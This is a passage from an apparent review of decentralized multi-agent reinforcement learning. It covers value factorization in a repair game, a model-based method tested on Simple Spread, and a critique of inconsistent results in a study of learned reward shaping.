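One repair is enough in the parallel system. But if the partner is equally likely to repair or wait, repairing earns −15 on average and waiting earns −55, so both agents learn to repair and the team gets −20 instead of the −10 it would get from one repair. Repairing also earns 40 more on average in the series system, where it is the correct choice. Bhustali and colleagues proved that VDN learns to have both agents repair in either system if all four outcomes are weighted equally, and that QMIX's monotonic form cannot represent the parallel game. The same averaging affects a decentralized critic early in training, before either agent has settled into a role.

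The agents can still find workable roles. In the parallel system, the best IACC policy never repairs the two components with the highest repair costs, and the other two agents each repair every five steps, with their schedules offset by three steps. They keep these schedules without a clock because, without inspections, each agent's estimate of its component's condition worsens in the same way after every repair, so its next repair always comes at the same interval.

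DCMAC's agents have all the available information, yet they fell 6.8 per cent short of the central plan because they choose at the same time. Two centrally controlled methods that learned joint actions came within about 1 per cent of the plan. DG-MAPPO's agents also share information and then choose separately, so messages about observations may not be enough in tasks with spare capacity. MAT's agents choose in sequence, which may be part of its advantage on StarCraft.

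The 10 per cent gap to SARSOP also combines the loss from training separately with the loss from acting separately. SARSOP's plan uses information that no single agent has, and nobody has calculated how well the best set of separate policies would do. Some of the gap may therefore remain under any training scheme whose agents act alone.

### Learning a private model of the world

Agents can also learn without sending anything to each other. Niedziółka-Domański (2026), in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a method for robots that have no communication link even during training. Each agent learns three things from its own experience: what state follows each of its actions, what reward it will receive, and how valuable each state is. It then picks the action with the highest

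$$\hat{r}(s, a) + \gamma V(\hat{s}').$$

Suppose an agent predicts that moving left gives a reward of −1 now and leads to a state worth −10, while moving right gives −2 and leads to a state worth −7. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving left is worth −10 and moving right is worth −8.3, so the agent moves right.

The method is meant to reduce the effects of non-stationarity. When teammates change their behaviour, an ordinary Q-learning agent's action values change directly with the new rewards. With this method, the change must first affect the agent's model, which learns from a large store of past experience, so the policy shifts more gradually. But an agent whose model lags behind acts on its teammates' old behaviour. Niedziółka-Domański did not measure how quickly policies changed and says such a measurement should probably support the claim.

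The tests used Simple Spread, also called cooperative navigation, in which agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. With three agents and 5 million steps, the method overtook MADDPG, while independent Q-learners did not improve at all. It was about level with MADDPG with four agents after 25 million steps, and also with eight agents after 7.5 million steps, when neither method had finished learning.

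Every agent in this task knows the positions of all the landmarks and all the other agents. The result therefore has the same limit as the 2018 method, because the agents need to see everything even though they don't need a central learner. Independent Q-learning is also a weak baseline because it replays stale experience. IPPO, which has done well elsewhere, was not among the baselines.

Niedziółka-Domański adapted the method for agents with a limited view by adding a network that retains information from past observations. The team's score improved during training in a 16 × 16 grid where eight pursuers had to catch 30 evaders, with two pursuers needed for each catch. The experiment did not compare the method with any other.

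### Learning extra rewards

A third idea is to give each agent better feedback. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave every agent a small network that produces an extra reward from what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent trains this network along with its policy. Earlier theory offers a safe form for such rewards,

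$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For a single agent, adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Akella's networks do not have to follow it, so an agent can learn to reward itself for something that does not help the team.

On Simple Spread with three agents, the study reports an average reward of −24.20 for agents with learned extra rewards, −23.19 for IPPO and 1.92 for MAPPO, and concludes that central coordination is necessary. There are several reasons to doubt that these scores are on the same scale. If they were, the 26-point gap between MAPPO and the agents with learned extra rewards would be strong evidence for central training.

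- The task's own reward is minus the distances between agents and landmarks, minus a penalty for collisions. It cannot be positive. All the scores in Niedziółka-Domański's tests of the same task are negative, including MADDPG's. A score of 1.92 has to include bonuses.
- Akella states that all three methods received the same bonuses, including 0.5 for each covered landmark. But the list of settings in the appendix gives them only to MAPPO and IPPO.
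- MAPPO's agents covered 0.27 of the three landmarks on average and IPPO's covered 0.96. The landmark bonus therefore favoured IPPO, which still scored 25 points lower.
- Some MAPPO teams started training with returns of about +19, far above their final score. An untrained team should not do better than a trained one.
- The reported size of the difference, measured in standard deviations, is 2.84. The published averages and standard deviations give about 42.

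Akella suggests another explanation for the landmark figures, that MAPPO's agents take up positions that reduce the total distance without covering any one landmark. That is possible, but it does not explain the positive score or the high starting returns. Most likely, MAPPO's rewards were counted differently.

The comparison between the two decentralized methods is more useful. The method with learned extra rewards did no better than IPPO, and the difference of about one point was not statistically significant. This is still limited evidence, because each method trained for at most 125,000 steps (5,000 episodes of up to 25 steps) with three random seeds. The three-agent teams in Niedziółka-Domański's study trained for 40 times as long.

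The study also argues that assigning credit without a central trainer is intractable, since each agent would have to consider $2^{|A|^{n-1}}$ combinations of its teammates' actions, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $n$ the number of agents. For three agents with five actions each, that is about 34 million. But two teammates with five actions each have only 25 combinations, and a decentralized critic learns an average value over them without listing them.
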